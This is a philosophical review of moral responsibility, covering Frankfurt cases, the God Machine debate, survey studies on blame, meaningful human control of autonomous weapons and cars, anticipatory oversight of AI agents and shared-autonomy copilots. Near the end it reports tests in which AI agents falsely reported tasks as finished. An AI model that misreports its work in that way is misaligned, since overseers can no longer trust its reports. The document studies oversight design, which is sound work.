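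Savulescu and Persson claim that women are by nature more altruistic and less aggressive than men, and that women are not less free because of it. They infer that making men more altruistic need not reduce men's freedom. A defender of the relational theory can accept the claim about women and reject the inference, because nobody imposed altruism on women, whereas someone would be imposing it on the men.

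The relational theory alone explains only what people lose when the machine changes their desires. To explain what Vera has lost, Pugh adds Pettit's idea that a power to interfere can make someone unfree even if it is never used.

Pugh thinks objections of this kind face a dilemma. The freedom they appeal to must be extremely valuable to justify leaving murderers free to act. But the more valuable it is, the harder it becomes to accept ordinary practices that seem to violate it. For example, a US naval detention unit painted its holding cells a shade of pink that studies had suggested would make people less aggressive. The paint influenced the prisoners without their consent and without giving them reasons, but few people would say that it undermined the foundations of morality.

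A follower of Pettit can partly answer this, because on his theory it matters whether anyone can check the power, not whether it works through paint or neurons. Prison staff who must justify their methods to a court have less power over prisoners than staff who can do as they please. But this answer raises a problem for Sparrow, who also objects to biomedical interventions because they treat a person as an object, whereas moral education addresses her as someone who can answer back. The prison paint does not address anyone either, so that objection would apply to it too.

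### Can someone be responsible but unfree?

Suppose the kindly master's slave thinks it over and, for good reasons, shares his food with a hungry neighbour. He deserves the neighbour's thanks, just as he would have deserved blame if he had stolen the neighbour's food instead. Neither judgement implies that he is a free man. Similarly, Persson and Savulescu can be right that Vera deserves praise for her decision, and Sparrow can also be right that she lives under a power that makes her politically unfree.

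The two sides do contradict each other if either draws a broader conclusion. Sparrow says that asking whether someone acts freely is also asking whether it is appropriate to hold them responsible. If the machine removed all of people's freedom in that sense, nobody under it would be responsible even for telling a small lie, and the slave would deserve no thanks for sharing his food. Sparrow's argument about power does not need this link between freedom and responsibility. Savulescu and Persson can't infer that Vera has lost only the freedom to commit terrible crimes from the fact that she deliberates undisturbed.

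Harris's disagreement with them is harder to resolve because both sides are talking about the same thing. If responsibility requires choices that can make a difference to the outcome, Vera is not responsible in the way they claim. The two sides need to settle whether PAP or something like it is true.

Vera's guidance control also depends on the machine leaving her actual reasoning alone. The machine reads her mind even when it changes nothing. Persson and Savulescu reply to worries about privacy by comparing it to an all-knowing God, whom believers do not accuse of violating their privacy, and they suggest there may be no right to privacy. Even if they are right, knowing about the machine can affect how people think. The lovers of freedom retrained themselves because of it, although it had never changed their decisions. They did so for their own reasons, so they may have kept guidance control.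 Someone too frightened to think an angry thought would have a weaker claim to it.

### Consent, exit and review

Savulescu and Persson say that the machine need not undermine the autonomy of people who connect to it voluntarily. They compare such people to Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When he begged to be released, the crew respected his autonomy by refusing. Sparrow accepts that people may bind themselves in this way, within limits, and says that at worst an earlier self tyrannises a later one.

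But Ulysses gave a specific order for one voyage. If someone consents to a machine that can later prevent more kinds of acts, she has not consented to everything it might do. Consent may help make the machine's operation her own in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, but it does not limit what the machine can do later. Savulescu and Persson also admit that criminals would be unlikely to volunteer, so ending serious crime would mean connecting some adults against their will.

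A right to disconnect would limit the machine's power over people. In the 2012 paper, Savulescu and Persson suggest that children connected to the machine could choose as adults whether to stay connected. This would protect people only if the machine could not influence their choice. A machine that can change people's intentions without their noticing could also make them lose interest in disconnecting. A reliable right to disconnect would also work against the machine's purpose, because a would-be murderer could use it.

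When Harris asked how anyone could regulate, challenge or review the machine, Persson and Savulescu proposed regular review by a democratically elected assembly. The assembly would decide borderline cases and might add an act to the list of prevented acts if people started committing it often. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would be permanently blacklisted, and others would be permanently permitted. If members of the assembly were about to remove an act from either permanent list, the machine would stop them.

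The permanent list of permitted acts would be a valuable limit on the machine, but this way of enforcing it undermines the review, because the machine would have power over the minds of the people who are supposed to supervise it. A constitution can also put some rights beyond the reach of a majority, but when a court strikes down a law, legislators can still argue that the court was wrong. The assembly would be an effective check only if the machine could not alter its members' decisions and the assembly had the power to switch the machine off. Sparrow doubts that a society with institutions strong enough to control such technology would still need it.

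Effective review could reduce domination without restoring anyone's ability to commit murder. Vera would still be unable to kill her rival, but she would no longer be subject to a machine that nobody oversaw. The assembly would also need a record of every intervention, and people would need to know when the machine had changed their minds. In the original story they never find out, so people whose minds it had wrongly changed would not know to complain.

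## How do people assign responsibility when someone else could have stepped in?

Persson and Savulescu expect readers to agree that Vera deserves praise when the God Machine stays idle, just as Frankfurt expected them to agree that Jones is responsible. Researchers have since asked members of the public to judge stories like these. They have also asked who is to blame when a human and a machine share the driving and a pedestrian dies.

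### The security guard

A survey about a Frankfurt case bears on the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) only if people accept that the agent could not have done otherwise and still hold him responsible. In two studies reported in *Frankfurt and the folk*, Miller and Feltz (2011) found that participants judged agents responsible, blameworthy and at fault even though the agents had no alternatives.

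Cova later borrowed one of their stories, in which a security guard decides to steal a car at the very moment when a device in his brain would have made him decide to. As in Mele and Robb's example, the device does not need to detect any sign of what he is about to do. According to Cova, whether participants thought the guard could have done otherwise did not influence how responsible they judged him to be.

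When Cova repeated the experiment, 91 per cent of those who agreed that the guard could not have avoided the theft held him responsible. In this group, 87 per cent found the question about responsibility easy. On average they took just over two minutes to read the story and answer all six questions, so they were probably giving their first reaction.

The story uses the phrase "on his own" three times, which may have influenced their answers. Those answers therefore cannot settle Levy's doubt about whether we are entitled to say that someone with such a device acts on his own.

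Cova was right to check whether participants thought the guard had an alternative, because people can be certain what someone will do and still think he has a choice. In an experiment in *One more time*, Al shoots his neighbour on a day that repeats in a time loop. Of 218 participants, 197 expected him to shoot in all 100 repetitions. More than nine in ten of those 197 still thought he had free will and a choice, and about four in five held him morally responsible.

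### Martin's choice in twenty countries

*For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues, 2019) tested a Frankfurt case in 20 countries and 16 languages. Scientists have secretly had a chip put in Martin's brain. Martin is considering killing his friend Adam, who is having an affair with Martin's wife. If Martin decides against it, the scientists will change his mind by strengthening his desire and his reasons to kill. He decides to kill Adam and does, so the scientists never interfere.

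Of the 2,887 people who read this story, the researchers excluded about one in eight for wrongly thinking that the scientists had to interfere. Of the remaining 2,525, 82 per cent said that Martin acted freely. On scales from 1 to 7, they gave him average ratings of 5.0 for control, 5.9 for blame and 6.0 for the punishment he deserved.

This is good evidence that people in many countries blame someone even when others could have intervened but did not, but weaker evidence against PAP. None of the four main questions was about whether Martin could have done otherwise. Because the scientists would wait for his decision, he could have decided to spare Adam, even though they would then have changed his mind. Participants may have blamed him for not making that decision.

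A second group read about a man who kills his wife and children in a universe where earlier events completely cause everything that happens. Nearly a third denied that earlier events completely caused the murder, although the story said so, and the researchers excluded them too. Among the rest, only 47 per cent said the killer acted freely. The average ratings were 3.3 for control and 4.7 for blame.

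Ordinary judgement therefore gives some support to Clarke's suspicion about moving from Frankfurt cases to determinism. People saw much less freedom and control when earlier events determined the killing than when a backup was waiting. But the stories also differ in length and in the killers' motives, so determinism may not explain the whole difference.

Answers also varied by region. Asian participants attributed less freedom and control to Martin than participants elsewhere did, and assigned him less blame and punishment. Their blame ratings were about 0.3 points lower than those of Europeans and 0.9 points lower than those of people in the Americas. In several Asian countries, participants blamed the two killers about equally. Hannikainen and colleagues suggest that people there pay more attention to a person's situation when they explain his actions.

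The participants also took a short test whose questions each had a tempting wrong answer. Those who did better tended to blame the determined killer less but Martin slightly more. The correlations were weak, but they don't suggest that people would excuse Martin if they thought harder about him.

### Wanting what one is forced to do

People might hold Martin responsible because his own deliberation produced the killing, as Fischer would say, or because he wanted Adam dead. In a Frankfurt case, both are usually true of the agent. Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005) separated wanting to do something from being free of pressure to do it in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*.

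In their first experiment, 72 students in philosophy classes read one of four stories about Bill, who discovers that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers seize their plane and order Bill to shoot Frank. In two of the stories, Bill had already decided to kill Frank and is glad of the chance. In the other two, he had forgiven Frank and is horrified. The stories also vary the pressure on Bill. Either eight hijackers threaten to kill Bill, Frank and ten other passengers if Bill refuses, or there are only three hijackers, anti-terrorist forces have surrounded the plane, and resistance might work.

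Bill shoots Frank in every version of the scenario. Participants rated Bill as more responsible when he wanted to shoot Frank (p < 0.02) and when he had a better chance of resisting the coercion (p < 0.03). In another of the team's experiments, the coercion came from a mind-control drug, and people still blamed the wrongdoer when the act was in character.

The hijacking is not a Frankfurt case, because the hijackers actually threaten Bill. It is closer to Frankfurt's earlier story, in which Jones receives a threat after he has made up his mind. Frankfurt would ask whether Bill fires because of the threat or because he had already decided to, and the story is consistent with both.

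The drug result is more of a problem for anyone who wants to use surveys to support Fischer. If a drug produces the action, the person does not act on his own reasons-responsive mechanism, so he lacks guidance control even if the action suits him. People who blame him anyway are responding to his character or his wishes. They may be doing the same when they blame Martin or the security guard. If so, their verdicts count against PAP but do not show that responsibility depends on guidance control.

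### Two drivers and one pedestrian

In all these stories the standby party wants the crime to happen. A driver-assistance system is meant to prevent harm, and it can fail in two ways. In a *missed intervention*, the main driver stays on a course that will kill a pedestrian, and the standby driver could swerve safely but does nothing. In a *mistaken intervention*, the main driver is on a safe course and the standby driver swerves into the pedestrian.

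Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) compared these failures in five studies. They focused mainly on cars in which a machine can override a human driver, as in Toyota's Guardian system, and cars in which a human supervises a machine driver, as in Tesla's Autopilot. Their first study also included cars with two human drivers or two machine drivers. Participants rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together.

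After a mistaken intervention, people blamed whoever had made the mistake. In the first study, blame ratings were about 64 points higher for the driver who swerved than for the one who had been on a safe course. Whether a driver was human or machine made no reliable difference, so when the machine wrongly took over from a human driver, the machine received more of the blame.

After a missed intervention both drivers are at fault, and people blamed humans more than machines.

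| Study | Participants in the analysis | What they read | Extra blame for human drivers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories about all four pairings | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories about mixed pairings | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas in which the car must hit one person or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Newspaper articles, with a nationally representative US sample | 2.6 |

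Every later study replicated the finding, but the size of the difference varied widely. It was smallest in the only nationally representative sample, at 2.6 points out of 100, which would be easy to overlook in any single case.

Having the last chance to act did not consistently change how much responsibility people assigned. Under the strategy test, by contrast, only the standby driver would be responsible if that driver could have steered the car either way.

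Participants blamed a machine less for the same error when its partner was human. In the first study, a machine that was the main driver received a blame score of 57 with a human on standby and 68 with another machine on standby. A standby machine scored 53 when the main driver was human and 68 when it was a machine. Perhaps participants divided the blame between a human and a machine but saw two machines in one car as a single party. Fischer and Ravizza would question that division, since they think two assassins can each be fully responsible for the same death.

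Awad and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people are unsure whether a machine is an agent at all. This fits the finding in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that people blame an AI more if they see it as having a mind. In that paper's first study, 180 people answered questions about wrongs committed by an AI, such as showing violent videos to children, and not about an AI that failed to stop a human.

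In the early fatal crashes of automated cars, someone who could have intervened did not. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry, and neither the car nor its driver braked. Rumours spread that the driver, who died, had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of it. Awad and colleagues see the same tendency to blame the human in their data. They expect juries to be too lenient towards manufacturers when both the human and the car make mistakes, and they suggest that safety standards may have to come from federal law. The difference in blame was small in their representative sample, which makes that forecast less certain.

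They also conjecture that the pattern extends to doctors and others who work with machines. If so, people would blame Hanna somewhat more than her AI if the AI let a harmful dose through when it could have stopped her. People would mostly blame the AI or its manufacturer if the AI changed a safe dose to a harmful one. But Hanna chooses her doses deliberately, whereas the drivers in these stories make errors, so the prediction may not hold if she meant to harm the patient.

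### Acting through a brain-computer interface

Hanna's AI is also connected to her brain, which might affect how people judge her. Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues (2021), in *Thoughts Unlocked by Technology*, surveyed 1,000 people aged 18 to 65 in Germany about brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a device. More than two-thirds had not known what such an interface was. The participants first watched a two-minute video in which a paralysed person moved a robotic arm and a woman flew a drone.

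Of these participants, 76 per cent agreed that the user is responsible for actions carried out through the interface, 18 per cent were neutral and 6 per cent disagreed. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that such an action is still a human action.

Users may be less willing to accept responsibility. Schmid and colleagues had earlier interviewed 24 people with experience of the technology, and report that they tend to deny responsibility, at least for actions that fail or cause harm. A user whose device has misread her may know better than an observer how little control she had, but she also has an obvious motive to blame the device.

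The survey asked only about general statements, and the people in the video were deliberately controlling a device that did what they wanted. We therefore cannot infer from the answers whether participants would hold Leo responsible for an insult that his speech implant added, or Hanna for a dose that her AI changed. Schmid and colleagues expect responsibility to become harder to assign as these interfaces use more AI.

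### Common opinion as evidence

Much of the support for PAP comes from how obvious it seems, so it matters whether people who have never studied the subject find it obvious. The surveys suggest that many of them readily blame someone even when they agree that he could not have avoided what he did. A defender of PAP can no longer assume that it is part of what everybody means by "responsible".

Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give such findings. Feltz (2008), in *The Relevance of Folk Intuitions to Philosophical Debates*, distinguishes traditional philosophers, who count only the judgements of people trained in philosophy, from experimental philosophers, who count everyone's. He argues that different groups have stable but different intuitions. If that is true of Frankfurt cases, there may be no single ordinary concept of responsibility for a survey to discover. Others dismiss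 the surveys because they think philosophers have never used intuitive judgements as evidence. Ota (2021) rejects the literal form of this claim.

Even complete agreement about the security guard would not settle the main arguments over PAP. Cova asked whether the guard could have avoided *stealing the car*, but some defenders of PAP rely on his power to avoid deciding *on his own* to steal it. Participants had no reason to consider whether that alternative is robust.

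A responsible person is a *proper* target of blame, but surveys measure how much blame people assign. Awad and colleagues rely on this difference between proper and assigned blame when they warn that juries may be too lenient towards manufacturers. If common opinion determined who was responsible, a jury that shared it could not be too lenient.

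## How has guidance control been applied to human control of AI?

When a human and a machine share the driving, people assign blame after a fatal crash, but engineers and regulators have to decide beforehand how much control the human should have. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an influential answer based on Fischer and Ravizza's theory. It extends guidance control from a single mind to people and machines acting together.

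The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Human-controllable AI* traces it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. The principle is that humans, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars accepted this principle without agreeing on what it required. In a briefing paper for Article 36, Roff and Moyes (2016) treated the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needed defining.

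In the Frankfurt case, Black's computer stands by while Jones decides. The roles are usually reversed in human control of AI, where an autonomous weapon or car acts while a human stands by, able to override it. If regulative control were all that mattered, a working override would be enough for human control.

### From responsiveness to tracking

Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the mechanism behind a person's action responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask the same about a larger mechanism that includes operators, software and the devices that connect them. They appeal to the extended mind hypothesis, but their proposal is easier to accept than the claim that an idle device is part of someone's mind. A machine that picks out a target helps produce the attack, so it meets Fischer's criterion for belonging to the mechanism.

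They call the responsiveness they require *tracking*, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and go to make coffee. While you are away, rain stops play and the BBC starts showing last year's final between the same two men. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, and switch off, sure he has won. Later that day he does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know he would be this year's champion.

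Nozick explains why by giving four conditions for a person S to know a proposition P. B(P) means that S believes P, and the symbol □→ means "if the first were the case, the second would be":

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. ¬P □→ ¬B(P). If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. P □→ B(P). If P were true, S would believe it, including in situations slightly different from the actual one.

Your belief about Federer fails the third condition, because you would have believed that he had won even if he had gone on to lose.

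The same conditionals apply to a machine. Suppose an image classifier has to tell wolves from huskies, and gets every new picture right. In its training photographs, most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it learned to detect snow. Let P be "this animal is a wolf" and let B(P) mean that the classifier labels the animal a wolf. If we showed it a husky in snow, it would label the husky a wolf, which violates the third condition. If we showed it a wolf on grass, it would presumably label the wolf a husky, which violates the fourth. Its perfect score on the new pictures is no evidence against either failure, because snow and wolves always appeared together in them.

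Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the relevant humans' moral reasons as well as to the facts. A weapon that detects children reliably must also hold its fire when their presence gives those humans a reason to call off the attack. If those humans' moral reasons were different, the weapon's behaviour would have to change accordingly.

Fischer and Ravizza's test requires very little reactivity. A weapon that always recognised children but held its fire only once would pass, though nobody would want to deploy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore set a stricter test, in which a machine must respond to reasons often enough for its purpose. A robot in a hospital, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

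### From ownership to tracing

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition becomes *tracing*. Philosophers already used this word for tracing a drunk person's responsibility back to the choice to drink. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, the path can lead to a different person. At least one human among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet two conditions:

1. She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
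2. She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may fairly react to her because of what it does.

Tracing requires the same person to understand the system's capabilities and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose programmers know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. Neither group meets both conditions, so if the weapon kills civilians there may be a responsibility gap.

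The words "in a position to" make tracing a less demanding condition than ownership. Phil, who thinks responsibility is a myth, does not own his mechanism on Fischer and Ravizza's account, but he is in a position to understand that others may fairly blame him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are inconsistent about this, because they also say that control may be missing if commanders do not *feel* that a weapon's actions are theirs.

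### Why an override is not enough

A human can be present and able to intervene but still have little control. She may be able to influence only the less important parts of a process, or have too little information to know when to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of someone whose whole task in an attack is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. She helps cause each attack, but her own reasoning about whether to attack plays no part.

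The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 is a less extreme case. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, point out that the override worked, so the car would have stopped before it hit the lorry if the driver had braked in time. But he may not have understood the limits of the system, which Tesla sold as "Autopilot", or his own limits in supervising it. His position was nearly the reverse of Jones's, since he could have changed the outcome but was no longer guiding the car.

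An override can also come too late to help. Modern airliners have systems that steer them away from a collision, and in a split-second emergency the pilot is normally supposed to let the system act, although he can overrule it. Van den Hoven argues that the pilot is therefore also responsible for checking, before he relies on the system, that it will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a crash he could no longer prevent. If the designers made such a check impossible, they may be responsible instead.

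Whether a human override is necessary is more controversial. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Nathan Wood argues that armed forces can permissibly use some weapons that select and attack targets with no human input or oversight at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this in principle, because a commander's reasons can shape what a weapon does long after she has launched it. But they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether her staff could switch it off immediately.

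### Whose reasons should the system track?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the reasons that matter must be human, but they do not say whose. The reasons could be the driver's, the designer's or the legislature's.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. A driver's intention to brake is a *proximal* reason. Her plan to get home safely is more *distal*, and so are the laws and values of her society. The 2016 Tesla responded well to its driver's proximal reasons, since it would have braked as soon as he did. It failed to respond to his more distal wish to arrive alive. It did not detect the lorry, and it was not designed to recognise that he was not going to take over, or to slow down and stop at the side of the road in response. Better automation would have served his reasons better, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more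 automation can mean more human control.

They suggest two rules that a car might follow:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that the first rule allows, respond to the most proximal.

In one example, Lucy drives home manually on a foggy night, and the car lets her until it detects a wreck ahead and steers around it. Her intention to go straight on conflicted with her plan to get home safely. A second driver sees the wreck and wants to drive past, but his car takes control and pulls over because the law requires him to help. On this theory, the second car may be under meaningful human control even though the only human in it has lost control of it.

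Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rules only as one possible policy. The rules need at least some exceptions, because a more distal reason is not necessarily a more important one. Taken literally, they would stop a driver from swerving across a solid line to avoid a child, because traffic law is more distal than her intention to swerve.

### Reasons people have and reasons they think they have

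Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds a different ambiguity, between *motivating* and *normative* reasons. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. That belief and desire are her motivating reason. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella, because no fact about the weather counts in favour of taking it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write about intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons, but Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative ones.

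His argument draws on Fischer and Ravizza. An addict who takes a drug acts on a motivating reason, since he wants a high and believes the drug will give him one. He lacks control because he cannot respond to normative reasons, in this case the facts that count against taking it. If a theory of human control over machines gets its plausibility from theories like this, it must be about normative reasons too.

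But some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If the risk of hitting a pedestrian is as much a reason for the car's designer as for its driver, then a car that responds to the risk tracks both people's reasons. Tracking then cannot tell us which of them is responsible.

Veluwenkamp considers three ways to resolve the problem. Defenders of the theory could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit them to rejecting many versions of consequentialism. They could return to motivating reasons and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's account. Or, as he prefers, they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible and use tracking only to specify how the system should behave.

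That solution weakens his argument, however. He inferred that tracking must concern normative reasons because theories of responsibility do, but this inference is less compelling once tracking no longer helps to decide who is responsible. He could defend the same conclusion more directly by arguing that we want machines to respond to what matters and not to people's mistakes about it, although designers would still have to rely on somebody's judgement of what matters.

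Sometimes the reasons do not settle what to do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) argues that such cases are a problem for both tracking and tracing. Suppose a patient could have either of two treatments with very different risks, and neither is better overall. A system that recommends the first responds to the doctor's reasons no worse than one that recommends the second, so tracking does not determine which recommendation would leave the doctor in control.

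### Setting an agent's norms in advance

These questions are more pressing for an AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself, because there may be no obvious moment to override it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. There would be little point in having the agent if she approved every message, but she would discover some kinds of harm too late if she only looked at overall patterns afterwards.

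The agent's actions may each be reasonable but have an unreasonable combined effect. Suppose it turns down meetings whenever her diary is full. Students tend to ask at short notice, so after a week it has turned away mostly students who needed supervision. It had a good proximal reason each time, but it failed to track her distal commitment to her students.

Baum and colleagues propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which she exercises control mainly before and after the agent acts. She first writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For this agent, they might be:

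- **Purposes:** answer routine messages and keep her diary in order.
- **Boundaries:** never send an unpublished manuscript outside the group.
- **Considerations:** supervising students matters more than talking to journalists.
- **Triggers for handing back control:** ask her when a request is unusual, or when several students in a row have been turned away.

The human then repeatedly inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. In effect, she sets a permitted range for the machine and gives it some guidance on how to choose within it. The triggers determine when she should step in, so anticipatory oversight supplements the override.

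Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to answer Veluwenkamp. Even if the ultimate reason for confidentiality is the same for everyone, it enters this agenda because she belongs to an institution with a confidentiality rule. The agent therefore tracks reasons that are hers because of her roles. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the theory to cases in which somebody has such a role. The theory seems to work for a secretary, but it is less clear how it would work for a car, where the driver, the manufacturer and the legislature all have roles that bear on the same manoeuvre.

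Baum and colleagues hold that if the agent does harm of a kind her role required her to guard against, she is *answerable* for it even if she made no mistake. She owes the people affected an explanation, and deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that she had no opportunity to respond to reasons against a harm she could not foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions. That opportunity may make it fair to ask her for an explanation, but it does not show that she guided the harmful message.

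Written agendas and inspection records could also create an illusion of control. Someone might approve them every month without reading them, just as an operator might press the button whenever the light goes on. Baum and colleagues think their requirements make such pretence easier to detect, but admit that the requirements do not prevent it.

### A theory of responsibility as a design standard

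Fischer and Ravizza's theory was meant for judging people, and it could mislead someone building a machine. Fischer can ignore Black's idle computer when he judges Jones, but an engineer would be making a serious mistake by leaving an emergency brake out of a safety assessment because nobody had used it yet.

A machine can also be terrible even when it is clear who is responsible for it. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage from an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this weapon is under meaningful human control. It does what she wants for her own bad reasons, and she fully understands it. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon would fail the tracking condition because it cannot respond to the presence of civilians, but the commander would be just as responsible.

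They reply that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally acceptable, but not sufficient. They also want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, not just to identify someone to blame. This gives designers a reason to care about responsibility in advance, provided that the person they identify can actually prevent harm. Otherwise a company could satisfy the tracing condition by appointing a well-informed person just to take the blame.

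Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, require that a person's responsibility match her ability and authority to control the system. They describe an employer who uses AI to score recorded job interviews on applicants' facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark but receives no explanation of the scores. By this standard, the employer can be fully responsible for choosing to use the system and for the pass mark, but responsibility for a biased score should fall at least partly on whoever could have found and corrected the bias.

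They also require designers to state the morally significant situations in which a system ought to operate, as well as those in which it *can*. Designers have to get this requirement, and the level of reliability that a weapon or a car should reach, from outside a theory of responsibility, for example from the laws of war or a judgement about acceptable risk. The most defensible way to use guidance control in design is therefore close to Veluwenkamp's third option, with tracing used to establish who must answer for the system and tracking used to describe how it should respond once somebody has settled which reasons count.

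Baum and colleagues similarly think the main task is to build systems whose risks are morally acceptable, rather than to find someone to blame. They cite tests of working AI agents that revealed eleven kinds of failure, including reporting a task as finished when it was not. They conclude that if nobody can yet build high-risk agents that people can properly inspect and correct, nobody should deploy such agents.

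## Do real AI copilots leave the human's reasoning to run?

When a research head oversees an AI agent, the agent acts and she steps in if she has to. With an AI copilot, the roles are again those in Frankfurt's story. A person steers a robotic arm, a cursor or a vehicle, and software assists or corrects her, which engineers call shared autonomy. How closely a copilot resembles Black's idle computer depends mainly on how it combines its commands with hers.

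### Blending two commands

One method, continuous blending, takes a weighted average of the two commands at every moment:

a = αu + (1 − α)r

Here u is the user's command, r is the machine's, and a is what the device does. α is the user's share of control, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes blending as a common way to share control. Some engineers let α stand for the machine's share instead, including Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*.

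Suppose Petra is steering a robotic arm towards a cup with a joystick, and α is 0.7. She tells the arm to move right at 10 centimetres per second, so u = (10, 0). The software has guessed that she wants a different cup, and its command is 6 centimetres per second to the right and 8 forwards, so r = (6, 8). Then:

a = 0.7 × (10, 0) + 0.3 × (6, 8) = (8.8, 2.4)

The arm moves off at about 15 degrees to the direction Petra chose. To move it straight right at 10 centimetres per second, she would have to command about 11.7 to the right and 3.4 backwards. If she let go of the joystick and the software kept sending the same command, the arm would drift towards the wrong cup at 3 centimetres per second.

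Whenever α is below 1, the machine contributes to every movement, and the arm does exactly what Petra commands only if the machine's command matches hers. Jones would have voted the same way without Black's computer, but the arm would move differently without r. By Fischer's criterion, the copilot is therefore part of the process that moves the arm.

Petra may still have guidance control. If she preferred another cup, she would push the joystick another way and the arm would mostly follow, so the combined process can respond to her reasons. She can also own that process if she knows roughly how it works. But Fischer defends Jones's control by pointing out that the other party did nothing, and we can't defend Petra's that way.

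Many systems adjust the split of control between the user and the machine as they run. According to Farhadi and colleagues, the machine typically gets a larger share as it becomes more confident about the user's goal. This helps when the machine's guess is right, but Petra has to push hardest against the machine when it is confident and wrong.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, asked 24 people to guide a robotic arm to various objects with a joystick while software steered it along a straight line to the goal. The arm moved only while the participant was using the joystick, so people could always stop it. As the software's share of control rose, the arm took shorter paths, but participants felt less in control.

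Participants could usually tell which of two attempts had more assistance when the machine's share differed by 20 percentage points, but most thought the two were the same when it differed by 10. A copilot could therefore alter someone's movements slightly without her noticing, and her experience would then be poor evidence of how much she was doing herself.

Participants also had a dial for setting the machine's share. The average setting was at or near one half in 54 per cent of attempts, but the dial started there, so participants may just have left it alone. *SAPS* (2026) mentions an earlier study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some preferred keeping control to getting the best performance.

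### Interventional assistance

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a copilot that is much more like a standby party. At each moment, either the user's command or the copilot's goes through unchanged, so α in the blending formula would always be 1 or 0.

The copilot does not know the user's goal, so it considers every goal she might have. For a list of n possible goals, the rule is:

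A = (1/n) Σ_g sign[Q(s, r | g) − Q(s, u | g)]

a = r if A = 1, and a = u otherwise

Q(s, u | g) estimates how well things will go if the device carries out the user's command u in situation s when the goal is g. The sign is +1 if the copilot's command would do better for that goal, −1 if the user's would, and 0 if they are equally good. The average is 1 only if the copilot's command is better for *every* goal on the list.

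McMahan and colleagues tested the copilot on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a rocket between two flags that can be in any of nine places. Suppose a player fires a thruster to drift towards the leftmost place. Even if the copilot's command is better for the other eight places, A is only (8 − 1)/9, or about 0.78, so the player's command goes through. If the player is about to flip the rocket over, the copilot's correction is better for all nine places, so it takes effect.

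The rule permits a range of commands, which can be wide. When the player's command is within that range, the copilot has worked out an alternative but has done nothing to the rocket, much as Black's computer monitors Jones and does nothing to his brain. However, the rule replaces even a harmless command, if it is clumsy and the copilot's is even slightly better for all nine places.

Eight people who had never played before flew 90 times alone, 90 times with this copilot, and 90 times with an older kind that adjusts every command towards what an expert would do. They did not know which system they were using.

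| Control | Landed at the flags | Crashed or left the area | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Always-on copilot | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Interventional copilot | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

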